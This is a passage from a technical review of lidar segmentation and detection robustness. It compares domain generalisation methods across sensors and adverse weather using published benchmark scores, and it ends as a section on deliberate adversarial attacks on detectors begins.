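Differences in how datasets define their classes also make the results harder to interpret. KITTI's car class leaves out vans, trucks, pickups and buses, while Waymo's detection boxes put all vehicles in one class. A detector that has learned to ignore pickups may therefore lose points on Waymo for missing them. In segmentation, Lehner and colleagues left out Waymo's road class because it includes driveways that cross the pavement, which SemanticKITTI's road class does not. They also merged Waymo's buses with its other vehicles, since SemanticKITTI doesn't distinguish them, and dropped nuScenes's motorcycle class, which includes three-wheelers such as auto rickshaws. These mismatches affect models with and without the fields, so they are unlikely to have created the gains, but they can lower both scores and make an average over 8 classes incomparable with one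 over 12.

The evidence is clearer for new countries than for new sensors. Statistical normalisation changes only the size of the cars, and it raised AP on Waymo by 8.4 points, so car size clearly mattered even at the lenient threshold. No comparable experiment changes only the lidar. Eskandar's thinned KITTI scans change only the beam count, but Eskandar used them to test ordinary detectors rather than ones trained on vector fields.

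### Newer detectors

The models in these tests date from 2018 to 2021, and the roof lidars used to record the datasets all spin. Part-A² was the strongest of the three detectors and gained the most, so there is no sign in the 2022 results that better detectors make the method redundant. The 2023 test by Li, Ma and Li is less encouraging, because the fields made almost no difference on cars and the detector, Voxel R-CNN, is slightly newer than Part-A². But the test's stricter IoU threshold may hide some of the benefit, since a detector could get better at finding unfamiliar cars and still draw boxes of the wrong size.

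## Do methods that are not adversarial do as well?

Some simpler methods seem to do at least as well as adversarial augmentation, especially when the new lidar has fewer beams than the old one. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers have rarely tested both kinds of method on the same model and data. Most of the alternatives deal with the beam pattern, which 3D-VField leaves unchanged when it slides points along their rays.

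### Imitating other lidars

Deleting beams from training scans is a simple way to prepare a model for a sparser lidar. Eskandar kept every second beam with a probability of 30% and every fourth beam with a probability of 20%. On KITTI scans thinned to 16 beams, this raised PV-RCNN's AP from 54.1 to 71.6 for cars and from 27.1 to 51.6 for pedestrians. A model trained on 16-beam scans scored 72.7 and 53.1. When the model was trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, whose scans cannot be reproduced by thinning alone, pedestrian AP rose only from 5.8 to 10.6, compared with 24.6 for a model trained on nuScenes.

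In *Complete & Label*, Yi, Gong and Funkhouser (2020) tried similar corrections in both directions between Waymo and nuScenes, as baselines for their own method. For Waymo to nuScenes, they deleted every other row of points from the Waymo scans. For nuScenes to Waymo, they added a point halfway between vertical neighbours in the nuScenes scans. The table gives mIoU over two classes, vehicles and pedestrians.

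| Trained on → tested on | No correction | Rows deleted or added | *Complete & Label* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → nuScenes | 42.9 | 46.0 | 50.2 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 46.2 | 55.6 | 59.8 |

Crude resampling achieved about 40% of the full method's gain in the first case and 70% in the second. Filling each gap with several interpolated points did slightly worse than adding one. If one beam hits the edge of a car and the next hits a wall behind it, interpolation puts points in the empty air between them.

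Instant domain augmentation, a 2023 method by Ryu, Hwang and Park, simulates the other lidar in more detail. Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* that the method merges successive source scans into a dense point cloud and simulates how another lidar would sample that cloud, including the distortion from the sensor's spin and the vehicle's movement. It needs accurate specifications for the lidar it imitates. Using the target lidar's specifications makes this domain adaptation under the strict definition, but a data sheet is much easier to obtain than a set of scans.

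Kim, Woo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rethinking LiDAR Domain Generalization* that a single scan contains many point densities. In KITTI, for instance, the rows of points on a car 90 m away are about as far apart as those on a car 30 m away in nuScenes. A model trained on KITTI has therefore seen sparse cars, but only distant ones. Kim and colleagues add a small module that learns separate features for different densities, so that the model can use features learned from distant objects to recognise nearby ones on a sparser sensor. They also widen the range of densities in the training data, and report better results than earlier domain generalisation methods.

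### Rebuilding the surface first

*Complete & Label* relies on all lidars sampling the same physical surfaces, even though their beam patterns differ. It fills in the missing surface before labelling, so the labelling network always works on point clouds of roughly the same density.

Learning to fill in surfaces requires no human labels. Yi and colleagues merge the scans in a sequence, fit a mesh to the combined points and sample it densely. A "virtual lidar" then takes the beam directions from a real scan, removes the points that would be hidden from the sensor, and keeps the point nearest to each direction. A network learns from pairs of thin and dense point clouds to predict which 20 cm cells contain a surface. A second network labels the completed surface, and the method copies those labels back to the original points.

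The completed surfaces are only approximate. With the nuScenes beam pattern, the IoU between predicted and true surface cells was only 28.8%, compared with 47.5% for Waymo's. Still, better completion led to better labels. Two improvements to the completion network raised the labelling network's mIoU from 46.6 to 50.2 when it was transferred from Waymo to nuScenes.

The second improvement, an adversarial loss, added 1.1 points. This loss pushes the completed patches to look like real surfaces, whereas adversarial augmentation searches for changes that make the labelling network fail.

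The standard version of Yi and colleagues' method counts as domain adaptation because it uses unlabelled target scans to learn the target's beam pattern. They also trained a version on Waymo alone, using a random 30% to 70% of its beam angles each time. This version scored 49.8 on nuScenes, against 50.2 with target scans and 42.9 without surface completion. On SemanticKITTI the scores were 59.6, 60.4 and 55.0. Most of the gain from surface completion therefore required no information about the target.

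### Accumulated scenes as a training target

Rist and colleagues leave the input scan unchanged and change what the model has to predict. They merge successive source scans using the vehicle's recorded motion. The model must label points throughout the merged scene from a single scan, including points on surfaces that the scan missed. It must also recognise empty space, which they sample along each ray between the sensor and the first surface the ray hits. They remove moving objects from every scan except the input so that a passing car doesn't leave a trail.

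They drop the empty-space output after training, so the model runs as fast as an ordinary one. But *Complete & Label* has to complete every scan before labelling it.

Their comparison includes DGLSS, a 2023 method that randomly thins the training scans and trains the model to extract similar features from the full and thinned versions. The table gives mIoU over ten classes, without intensity for the first two methods.

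| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary training | Accumulated scenes | DGLSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI → nuScenes | 36.4 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| SemanticKITTI → Waymo | 36.3 | 36.0 | 40.7 |
| nuScenes → SemanticKITTI | 48.7 | 47.2 | – |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 45.0 | 52.5 | – |
| Waymo → SemanticKITTI | 49.2 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 43.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 |

Accumulated scenes raise scores by about 7 points for transfer between nuScenes and Waymo, but slightly lower every score that involves SemanticKITTI. Rist and colleagues suspect that differences in scenery explain this more than differences between sensors, since nuScenes and Waymo mostly show dense cities while KITTI also covers highways and less populated areas. For their own models, they also combined the last five nuScenes scans into one input. This makes the sensor gap smaller than in tests with single scans.

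### Consistent predictions across views

*Cross-view Domain Generalization via Geometric Consistency for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a larger change, from lidars on vehicles to lidars on drones and aircraft. A lidar on a car mostly scans the fronts of buildings, while one in the air mostly scans their roofs.

The method creates several versions of each training scene by adding points, removing points, and hiding surfaces that a sensor at another position couldn't see. It then trains the model to make consistent predictions across all versions, both of the labels and of which parts of the scene are occupied.

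To add points, the method estimates the flat plane that best fits the surface around each original point and places new points on a disc in that plane. If the disc has radius $r$, the distance of a new point from the centre is

$$\rho = r\sqrt{\xi}$$

where $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The square root spreads the points evenly over the disc. Half its area lies more than $0.71r$ from the centre, and so do half the points, on average. Without the square root, they would bunch up in the middle.

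Most of the new points fall between the original beams, where 3D-VField never puts points. That is reasonable here, because an airborne lidar's rays differ from those of a lidar on a car. Zhao and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms earlier ones across six datasets with different viewpoints. However, moving from a car to an aircraft is a much larger change than switching between two roof lidars, so the method's advantage may not hold for the smaller change.

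### Adding a second dataset

Rist and colleagues also trained ordinary segmentation models on two datasets and tested them on the third. The mIoU scores below use the same ten classes as before.

| Tested on | Trained on the better of the other two | Trained on both | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 49.2 | 52.0 | 61.1 |
| nuScenes | 43.4 | 52.7 | 69.7 |
| Waymo | 45.0 | 50.6 | 74.7 |

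Adding a second dataset always helped, and on nuScenes it improved the score more than accumulated scenes did (9.3 points against 6.8). It also increased the number of training scans by 70% or more, so some of the improvement may come from the extra scans rather than the second sensor. Rist and colleagues conclude that pooling data doesn't solve domain generalisation, and the remaining gaps of 9 to 24 points support this. Pooling can also lower scores on the datasets used for training. A model trained on all three datasets scored 4 points lower on nuScenes and 6 points lower on Waymo than models trained on each alone, although it scored 2.5 points higher on SemanticKITTI.

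Borrowing only the objects from a second dataset helped less. When Eskandar pasted KITTI objects into Waymo scans, PV-RCNN's AP for cars on nuScenes was 20.6, almost the same as without pasting. Pasting Waymo's own objects had lowered the AP.

### Changing the detector

Eskandar mainly asked how much a detector's design affects its performance on unfamiliar data, before any domain adaptation. Averaged over six tests covering changes of sensor, place and weather, the AP for cars ranged from 29.4 to 41.3 across the nine detectors. PointPillars, which Lehner and colleagues used to develop 3D-VField, scored 34.0.

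VOTR-TSD had the best average for cars. Its backbone, the part of the network that turns points into features, is a transformer, which can combine information from a wider area than the more common 3D convolutions. Eskandar concludes that transformers are more robust when they also receive features from individual points. PV-RCNN, a similar detector with convolutions, averaged 38.9 for cars and was slightly better for pedestrians (30.1 against 29.6). But VOTR-TSD's lead on cars comes entirely from the nuScenes to KITTI test, where it scored 26.3 against 10.5. Across the other five tests, PV-RCNN was ahead by 0.3 points, so the case for transformers is fairly weak.

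Adjusting a detector's anchor boxes matters much more when car sizes differ between datasets. Between Waymo and KITTI, using smaller anchors at test time raised PointPillars' score from 10.5 to 65.1 and VOTR-TSD's from 14.5 to 52.6, so the simpler PointPillars overtook the more robust VOTR-TSD. Between nuScenes and KITTI, SECOND's score rose from 5.0 to 41.6. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the adjustment relied on labelled target data.

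Training with several anchor sizes doesn't have the same effect. With three sizes, SECOND's AP rose from 18.7 to 21.2 on nuScenes but fell from 16.4 to 14.6 on KITTI. CenterPoint, which uses no anchors, scored only 13.9 on KITTI. The best test-time anchors were smaller than the training anchors even when cars in the target dataset were larger, which a simple correction for car size can't explain.

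Eskandar found that taller voxels help with sparser sensors. Beams 0.43° apart hit a vertical surface 10 m away every 7.5 cm, and removing half of them doubles the spacing to 15 cm. This reduces the share of voxels on that surface that contain points from about 83% to 42% if the voxels are 6.25 cm high, but only from 100% to 83% if they are 12.5 cm high, so the input changes less with taller voxels. On 16-beam KITTI, the taller voxels improved the mean AP over three classes by 3 to 7 points, while results on the original scans changed by 2 or 3 points.

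In rain, detectors trained on clean Waymo data already matched those trained on the Kirkland scans, and mixing the two didn't help. Adding Kirkland's training data lowered PV-RCNN's AP on Kirkland from 55.5 to 54.2 for vehicles and from 22.2 to 21.3 for pedestrians. SPG, an adaptation method that restores missing points, scored 53.5 for vehicles but 26.4 for pedestrians. CenterPoint scored higher on pedestrians, at 30.7, without any adaptation. Eskandar didn't vary the amount of clean data on its own, so we can't tell from these tests how much of the result depends on that amount.

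### Two comparisons with methods that use target information

Lehner and colleagues compared their method with two that use target information. The first was statistical normalisation, with which PointPillars scored 49.27 on Waymo. Adding their vector fields raised the score to 51.32. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the combined improvement.

Normalisation doesn't keep points on their rays. Making a car 80 cm longer moves each end by 40 cm, or about 1.1° when the lidar sees the car side-on from 20 m away. Matching the size of cars in the target domain evidently mattered more here than producing a scan the original lidar could have recorded.

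The second comparison was with *Complete & Label*, which gained 12.3% over its own baseline on Waymo and 13.3% on nuScenes. The fields gained 22.4% and 8.5% over Cylinder3D. Lehner and colleagues used percentages because the baselines differed, but percentage gains over different baselines still aren't equivalent. Cylinder3D was also trained on 19 classes instead of 10, which is harder.

The two methods' Waymo scores are based on different labels. Yi and colleagues took theirs from the 3D boxes around objects, which can include some road surface, while Lehner and colleagues used the point labels that Waymo added later. The choice of classes can also make a large difference. In Rist and colleagues' experiments from SemanticKITTI to nuScenes, accumulated scenes lowered mIoU by 1.9 points with one set of about ten classes and raised it by 4.2 with another.

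Training on SemanticKITTI also puts *Complete & Label* at a disadvantage. With that training set it gained 5.7 points on Waymo and 3.7 on nuScenes, but when trained on nuScenes it gained 13.5 on Waymo and 10.2 on SemanticKITTI. The comparison shows that adversarial augmentation can compete with a method that has seen target scans, but not which of the two is better.

### Which methods lead, and can they be combined?

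No method leads in all the published sensor-to-sensor tests. In Rist and colleagues' 2026 comparison, 3DLabelProp, from 2023, did best between SemanticKITTI and nuScenes. It carries labels forward from earlier scans and uses the accumulated points as input, so it needs a sequence of scans. Trained on SemanticKITTI, it scored 42.7 on nuScenes, against 32.5 for accumulated scenes and 31.6 for *Complete & Label*. From Waymo to nuScenes, accumulated scenes were slightly ahead of DGLSS. The comparison is far from complete because it leaves out instant domain augmentation and the density method of Kim and colleagues.

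It also leaves out adversarial augmentation. The nearest substitute is to compare three papers that report transfer from SemanticKITTI to nuScenes. They used nearly the same classes, and their ordinary models all scored between 25.8 and 28.3. The vector fields added 2.2 points, *Complete & Label* 3.7 and accumulated scenes 4.2. This order is tentative, because Rist and colleagues used five scans as input and list an extra class, but it suggests that the vector fields are not the best choice for a sparser lidar.

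Eskandar cites 3D-VField but does not test it. Li, Ma and Li compared it directly with their own density-resampling method for detection, in the 2023 test where 3D-VField made almost no difference on cars.

There is little reason to choose only one approach. Lehner and colleagues applied the fields on top of standard augmentations and then combined them with normalisation, and performance improved each time. Rist and colleagues suggest combining accumulated scenes with methods that alter the input, but they haven't tested this.

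Deleting beams should be easy to combine with the fields, since every remaining point of a deformed car would still lie on its ray. Accumulated scenes would take more work, because the fields move points along rays from one sensor position, while the merged points on a parked car come from several. Unless the method deformed those points to match, the model would receive a deformed car as input and the original car as part of the correct answer.

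## Does choosing the most harmful corruptions help in fog, snow and rain?

Choosing the most harmful corruptions helps a little in bad weather, but corrupting the training scans at random gives most of the benefit. On SemanticSTF, a dataset of foggy, rainy and snowy scans, randomly shifting and deleting points raises a standard model's mIoU by about 7 percentage points, and learning which points to delete adds about 1 more. A method from 2025 that changes the network instead of the training scans scores higher than any of the adversarial methods.

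### What weather does to a scan

Automotive lidars mostly use near-infrared light, which travels badly through water. *Towards Generalized Range-View LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that snowflakes produce more false points in mid-air than raindrops do, because snowflakes are larger and more irregular. A wet road can also create false points that appear too far away, because the pulse bounces off the water to another surface before it returns.

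In uniform fog, a pulse loses the same fraction of its strength with every metre it travels, out and back. An echo from range $r$ is therefore $e^{-2\alpha r}$ times as strong as in clear air, where $\alpha$ describes the density of the fog. At $\alpha = 0.03$ per metre (visibility of about 100 m), an echo from a car 10 m away has 55% of its clear-air strength, and one from 50 m has 5%. If the echo is too weak, the lidar records no point for the car. If a nearby droplet returns a stronger echo than the car, the lidar may record the droplet instead.

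Park, Kim and Shim (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather*, sorted these effects into four types and tested each separately. They trained MinkNet on clear SemanticKITTI scans, measured an mIoU of 63.9 on the validation scans, and then corrupted those scans.

| Corruption | Mild version | mIoU | Severe version | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
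| Points deleted at random | 50% | 61.8 | 90% | 27.7 |
| Points moved to a tenth of their distance | 50% | 57.2 | 90% | 24.3 |
| Random noise in positions | 5 cm | 53.2 | 25 cm | 35.0 |
| Random noise in intensities | 0.05 | 62.3 | 0.25 | 56.8 |

Losing half the points has little effect. Noise in the point positions does the most damage on flat surfaces. With 25 cm of noise, the IoU for road drops from 93.8 to 9.9, while the IoU for cars drops only from 96.8 to 93.8.

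Park and colleagues concluded that lost and shifted points are the main problem and that intensity matters much less. Their test supports this only weakly, because nobody matched the severities to real weather. Also, if the intensity noise was centred on zero, as is usual, it left the average intensity unchanged, whereas fog and rain lower it. Results on real scans, such as those from the 2025 method, suggest that intensity matters more than they concluded.

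### The test on SemanticSTF

Researchers train a model on clear-weather data, either SemanticKITTI or the simulated SynLiDAR, and score it on the SemanticSTF validation set, using 19 classes.

Small differences in score on this test mean little. *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five runs of the model trained on SemanticSTF, and its mIoU varied from 54.6 to 55.7. Its IoU for motorcyclists, a very rare class that counts as much towards mIoU as road does, varied from 0 to 11.1. The evaluation also skips points that the dataset marks as invalid. These presumably include many of the false returns, so a model may not be penalised for labelling a cloud of snowflakes as a pedestrian.

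### An agent that learns which points to drop

Park and colleagues' method corrupts each training scan in two steps. The first, selective jittering, is random. It picks a range of distances or a sector of angles and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (1 cm for positions) to the positions and intensities of the points there. The remaining points move only along their rays.

The second step, learnable point drop, relies on a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For each scan:

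1. The segmentation model labels the jittered scan. Its loss $L_{\text{aug}}$ and its entropy $H_{\text{aug}}$, which measures how undecided its predictions are, form the agent's state together with the points themselves.
2. The agent acts by choosing which points to delete, and therefore also how many.
3. The segmentation model labels what is left, which gives a new loss $L_{\text{drop}}$ and entropy $H_{\text{drop}}$.
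4. The agent receives the reward

$$r = (L_{\text{drop}} - L_{\text{aug}}) + (H_{\text{drop}} - H_{\text{aug}})$$

If the deletions raise the loss from 0.8 to 1.1 and the entropy from 0.5 to 0.7, the reward is 0.5. (A diagram in the main paper has the signs reversed, which would reward harmless deletions. The formula here follows the supplement by Park and colleagues and fits their description of the method.)

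The agent estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and improves the estimate by reducing

$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $Q'$ is a frozen copy of the network, and $\gamma = 0.99$ sets how much later rewards count. The segmentation model meanwhile trains on both the jittered and the thinned scans.

The dropping, unlike the jittering, is adversarial in the sense used so far, because the agent is rewarded for raising the model's error. In one respect it is closer to the algorithm of Volpi and colleagues than 3D-VField is, because the agent keeps attacking the current model instead of a frozen one. But part of the reward is for raising the model's uncertainty rather than its error, and trial and error isn't guaranteed to find the worst deletions.

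Park and colleagues argue that the agent's choices also resemble the effects of fog, because it deletes more points at long range. It removes 19% of the points within 10 m and 27% of those between 80 and 90 m. The resemblance is weak, because in the fog of the earlier example, an echo from 85 m would keep less than 1% of its strength.

### Learned dropping against random dropping

The table shows the mIoU of MinkNet trained on SemanticKITTI. The overall score can be higher than the score for every individual kind of weather, presumably because a class that is missing from the rainy scans, for example, gets an IoU of zero there if the model predicts it even once.

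| Training | Dense fog | Light fog | Rain | Snow | All of SemanticSTF | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.7 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| With jittering | 33.4 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 33.5 | 38.7 | 61.2 |
| With jittering and learned dropping | 36.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 33.1 | 39.5 | 62.8 |

Jittering accounts for 7.3 of the 8.1 points gained, and jittering every point in the same way, with no selection, gains 5.5. Learned dropping adds the other 0.8. It helps most in dense fog, slightly lowers the score in snow, and recovers more than half of the points that jittering loses in clear weather.

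That 0.8-point gain depends heavily on the agent's settings. Park and colleagues tried twelve other settings, changing the agent's batch size, its discount $\gamma$ or how long it explores. Nine scored below the 38.7 that jittering reaches without any agent, and one matched it. Nearly a quarter of the full 8.1-point gain comes from motorcyclists, whose IoU rose from 13.8 to 50.4. The same corruptions also improved two networks other than MinkNet, raising SPVCNN by 10.3 points and CENet by 7.8.

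Park and colleagues give no mIoU for random dropping, so their table can't show whether the agent's choices matter or whether dropping points at random would work as well. Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a control, training MinkNet with purely random corruptions that deleted between 20% and 80% of the points and added position noise of 1 to 5 cm. It scored 38.7, while the learned method, given the same ranges, scored 39.6. With SynLiDAR as the source, random corruptions scored 24.9 and the learned method 25.9.

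Learning which corruptions to apply therefore scores about 1 point higher than choosing them at random. Even that gap may overstate the benefit, because the learned method also kept its selective jittering, and each figure seems to come from a single run. When Li and colleagues re-ran the learned method with its original, narrower ranges, it scored 37.8 after 15 passes through the data and 38.6 after 50. Random corruption over a wide range thus does as well as learned corruption over a narrow one.

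### Pointing the agent at edges and corners

Cheong and An (2025), in *Source-Only Cross-Weather LiDAR via Geometry-Aware Point Drop*, give the agent more information about the shape of the scene. They argue that a segmentation model tends to fail at the boundaries between objects, for instance by merging a bus into the building behind it, and that the agent can't locate those boundaries from loss and entropy alone.

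For each point $p$, their method finds $K$ neighbours $p^1, \dots, p^K$ within a limited window of the scan, computes the mean position $\mu$ in that window, and then takes two distances:

$$d^{(1)} = \lVert p - \mu \rVert, \qquad d^{(2)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert p^k - \mu \rVert$$

A point in the middle of a car door has neighbours on every side, so $\mu$ lies close to it and $d^{(1)}$ is small. At the edge of the door, most neighbours lie to one side, so $d^{(1)}$ is larger. The second distance is large where points are sparse. The window wraps around the scan, so points at 359° and 1° count as neighbours.

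A small network turns these measurements into a description of each point, and the method averages the descriptions over coarse grid cells. The agent then chooses one cell and the share of its points to delete. The agent's reward is the rise in segmentation loss minus a penalty. The segmentation model's training also puts more emphasis on points whose geometry marks them as vulnerable.

The full method scores 39.2 on SemanticSTF. Cheong and An report this as a gain of 3.4 points over the method of Park and colleagues, which they list at 35.8, but Park and colleagues' own paper reports 39.5. Cheong and An's ablation is a better guide to the gain. Dropping without the geometric information scores 38.0, the geometric information without dropping scores 38.3, and the two together score 39.2. Learned dropping again adds about 1 point, but the ablation again doesn't include random dropping for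 comparison.

The result also depends on the window size and the number of neighbours. Cheong and An tried four combinations, and the other three scored between 37.1 and 38.0, no better than dropping points without the geometry. They repeated the main experiment with three random seeds and call the improvement consistent, but they don't report the spread. They list scans with large gaps among the remaining failures, where the agent may delete too many of the few points left.

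### Corruptions that destroy the meaning of the points

Deleting enough points makes the labels wrong. If only a few points remain of a car beside a hedge, they may look exactly like vegetation, and a model trained to label them "car" learns a false association. Li and colleagues call this semantic shift. They distinguish it from semantic confusion, the mistakes a model makes even on clean scans, such as mixing up road and pavement. Training should correct semantic confusion, but it should not penalise the model for failing to recognise a car when the remaining points no longer resemble one.

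Their method, A3Point, is designed to distinguish the two. A second network compresses the model's predictions on clean scans into 32 typical patterns for each class, and A3Point records how much the predictions vary around each pattern. When the model is run on a corrupted scan, A3Point compares its predictions for each region with the nearest pattern for that region's labelled class. A region more than three standard deviations away counts as shifted. In shifted regions, A3Point ignores the label and pulls the prediction towards the nearest pattern of any class. Elsewhere it trains on the labels as usual.

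A3Point draws the strength of its corruptions at random, so they are not adversarial. The table gives MinkNet's mIoU on SemanticSTF after training on SemanticKITTI. At the excessive level, the corruptions delete up to 99% of the points and add up to 10 cm of noise.

| Dropping and jittering | Labels always trusted | With A3Point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| Light | 37.6 | 38.5 |
| Moderate | 38.0 | 40.4 |
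| Heavy | 37.1 | 40.5 |
| Random, from light to heavy | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| Excessive | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Random, from none to excessive | 36.5 | 41.2 |

Random corruption accounts for 7.3 points of the 9.9-point gain. Ignoring the labels in shifted regions adds 1.5 points, and pulling predictions towards a known pattern adds 1.1. Together, these two ways of handling ruined labels add 2.6 points here, more than twice as much as choosing the deletions well.

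In adversarial augmentation generally, rewarding an agent for raising the loss doesn't distinguish difficult scans from scans whose labels no longer fit, and the latter may well be the easier way to raise it. Lehner and colleagues made a similar point about unrecognisable cars. The obvious next experiment would be to combine an agent with A3Point's treatment of labels, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

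More corruption can make results worse, even with that treatment. Besides dropping and jittering, A3Point uses secondary augmentations such as scaling, flipping and general noise. When Li and colleagues made these heavier and changed nothing else, mIoU on SemanticSTF fell from 41.3 to 40.1 and then to 37.5. With SynLiDAR as the source it fell from 27.2 to 24.5, and on SemanticKITTI itself from 62.5 to 55.8. They conclude that the improvement comes from dropping and jittering and that the other augmentations should stay mild. Heavy scaling and noise also add plenty of variety, so variety alone doesn't help.

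Training with A3Point takes 41.3 hours, compared with 32.4 for random corruption alone and 24.4 for ordinary training. It also needs about twice as much memory, but the finished model runs no slower.

### Separating geometry from intensity

*Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* starts with a much simpler experiment, leaving intensity out of the input. This raised a small MinkNet's mIoU on SemanticSTF from 24.4 to 37.3 and lowered it on SemanticKITTI by only 1.2 points. The gain on SemanticSTF is larger than any of the corruption methods achieved, and removing intensity adds no computation. The result also contradicts the conclusion that intensity hardly matters.

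The paper attributes the change in intensity to the weather, but the breakdown by weather makes this doubtful. Ignoring intensity improved the model's score by 11.7 points in light fog, 10.7 in snow, 7.0 in rain and only 2.8 in dense fog. Dense fog weakens the pulses most, so if weather were the cause, the gain should have been largest there. A difference between the lidars, or in how the two datasets scale their intensities, would fit the pattern better. On Waymo, where weather was a minor factor, ignoring intensity had also produced nearly all of the vector fields' average gain.

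The method built on this finding, GRC, keeps the intensity but processes it separately. One branch of the network receives only positions, in voxels. The other receives only intensities, arranged as a flat image of the scene as the lidar sees it. Each branch outputs a feature $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, and the network combines them as

$$f = w\,\mu_{\text{geo}} + (1-w)\,\mu_{\text{ref}}, \qquad w = \frac{e^{1/\sigma_{\text{geo}}}}{e^{1/\sigma_{\text{geo}}} + e^{1/\sigma_{\text{ref}}}}$$

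If the uncertainty is 0.5 for geometry and 1 for intensity, geometry gets a weight of $e^2/(e^2+e) = 0.73$. The model can in principle rely on the positions where snow has corrupted the intensities. A second step passes on a summary of the whole intensity image, because it often preserves the outlines of objects even when individual values are unreliable.

Simply adding the two branches together scored 36.5, slightly worse than leaving intensity out. A training term that pushes the branches to discard noise and carry different information raised the score to 38.6. The weighting by uncertainty raised it to 41.2, and the summary raised it to 42.5.

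This is 3.0 points above learned dropping, even though learned dropping used a network with more than twice as many parameters. On the same larger MinkNet, GRC scores 43.7, a lead of 4.2 points. GRC trained on one RTX 4090 GPU, while Park and colleagues used four A6000s, but it made 50 passes through the data instead of 15, so the saving in computation is smaller than the number of GPUs suggests. Unlike learned dropping, GRC also makes the finished model slower, because it has two branches. The small MinkNet processes 25 scans a second on its own and 19 with GRC.

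### Simulating the weather

Physics-based simulation takes clear scans and computes what fog, rain or snow would have done to them, with equations like the one for fog above. In principle it captures effects that random corruption ignores, such as the rapid loss of distant points, but it needs a separate model for each kind of weather and a guess at the severity. Park and colleagues put the time for simulating weather across SemanticKITTI's training scans at over 12 hours, while their own corruptions add 2.3 hours to a 3.4-hour training run. That comparison is a little unfair, because simulated scans can be reused for every later model, whereas the agent must be trained again each time.

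UniMix, a method from 2024, combines simulated weather with a teacher model that guides the model being trained. Trained on SemanticKITTI, it scored 31.4 on SemanticSTF, against 36.3 for learned dropping on what appears to be the smaller MinkNet. When both were trained on SynLiDAR instead, UniMix scored 23.4 and learned dropping 20.5. Neither comparison separates the effect of the simulated weather from that of the teacher. UniMix reached 37.2 when it also used unlabelled scans of real bad weather, which makes it domain adaptation.

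If much of the gap on SemanticSTF comes from differences in sensor and scenery, even a perfect weather simulator would not close that part. Learned dropping gained 7.4 points in light fog but only 5.3 in dense fog, which also suggests that these methods correct for more than weather. Rain can be hard to learn from in any case, as Eskandar found with detectors trained on rainy scans.

### The scores side by side

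The table collects the main mIoU scores on SemanticSTF. The small MinkNet has 5.4 million parameters and the large one 21.7 million.

| Method | Network | Trained on SemanticKITTI | Trained on SynLiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | small MinkNet | 24.4 | 15.0 |
| Ordinary training without intensity | small MinkNet | 37.3 | – |
| GRC | small MinkNet, extended | 42.5 | 23.5 |
| Ordinary training | large MinkNet | 31.4 | 15.5 |
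| Random dropping and jittering | large MinkNet | 38.7 | 24.9 |
| Learned dropping and jittering | large MinkNet | 39.5 | 20.5 |
| A3Point | large MinkNet | 41.3 | 27.2 |
| GRC | large MinkNet, extended | 43.7 | – |
| Geometry-aware dropping | – | 39.2 | 22.1 |
| UniMix (simulated weather) | – | 31.4 | 23.4 |

With ordinary training on SemanticKITTI, using the larger network raises the score by 7 points, almost as much as everything Park and colleagues added to it, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which network was used. GRC scores highest when trained on real source data, and A3Point scores highest when trained on simulated data. They change different things and could probably work together, but Li and colleagues leave GRC out of their comparison. None of these comparisons include 3D-VField, so its effect in bad weather remains unknown.

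The method with the best average score doesn't have the best score for people, a class to which *No Thing, Nothing* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives special attention. On the large MinkNet, learned dropping reaches an IoU of 55.4 for people, compared with 45.8 for ordinary training and 45.3 for A3Point. GRC reaches 52.9 on the small MinkNet. None of the published controls shows whether the agent or the jittering is responsible for learned dropping's higher score.

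## Does it protect against deliberate attacks?

Adversarial augmentation protects a detector well against the kind of attack used in its training. Researchers have rarely tested whether that protection extends to other attacks, and the few relevant results are discouraging.

### An opponent who chooses the input

Snow or a new make of lidar changes a scan without regard to a model's weaknesses, whereas an attacker looks for them. Write $p(t)$ for how often a change $t$ occurs in ordinary traffic and $m(t)$ for the share of cars that a detector misses when it does. The two miss rates are then

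$$\text{traffic: } \sum_t p(t)\,m(t) \qquad\qquad \text{attacker: } \max_t\, m(t)$$

Suppose that 100 kinds of roof load are equally common, and that a detector misses every car carrying one particular kind but finds all the rest. In traffic it misses only 1% of loaded cars, but an attacker who knows which kind it misses can hide any car by giving it that load. Training that improves the average detection rate may leave this weakness in place. Fixing the weakness raises the average for loaded cars by only one percentage point, and does not help with other kinds of change, such as a lidar with half the beams.

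A defence also has to work against an attacker who knows about it. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, attacked PointPillars by shifting points up to 10 cm, which left it with 7% of its usual score. Rotating each attacked scan by 22.5° before detection raised that to 60%. When they recomputed the attack for rotated scans, the figure fell back to 8%.

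### Random and adversarial objects on the roof

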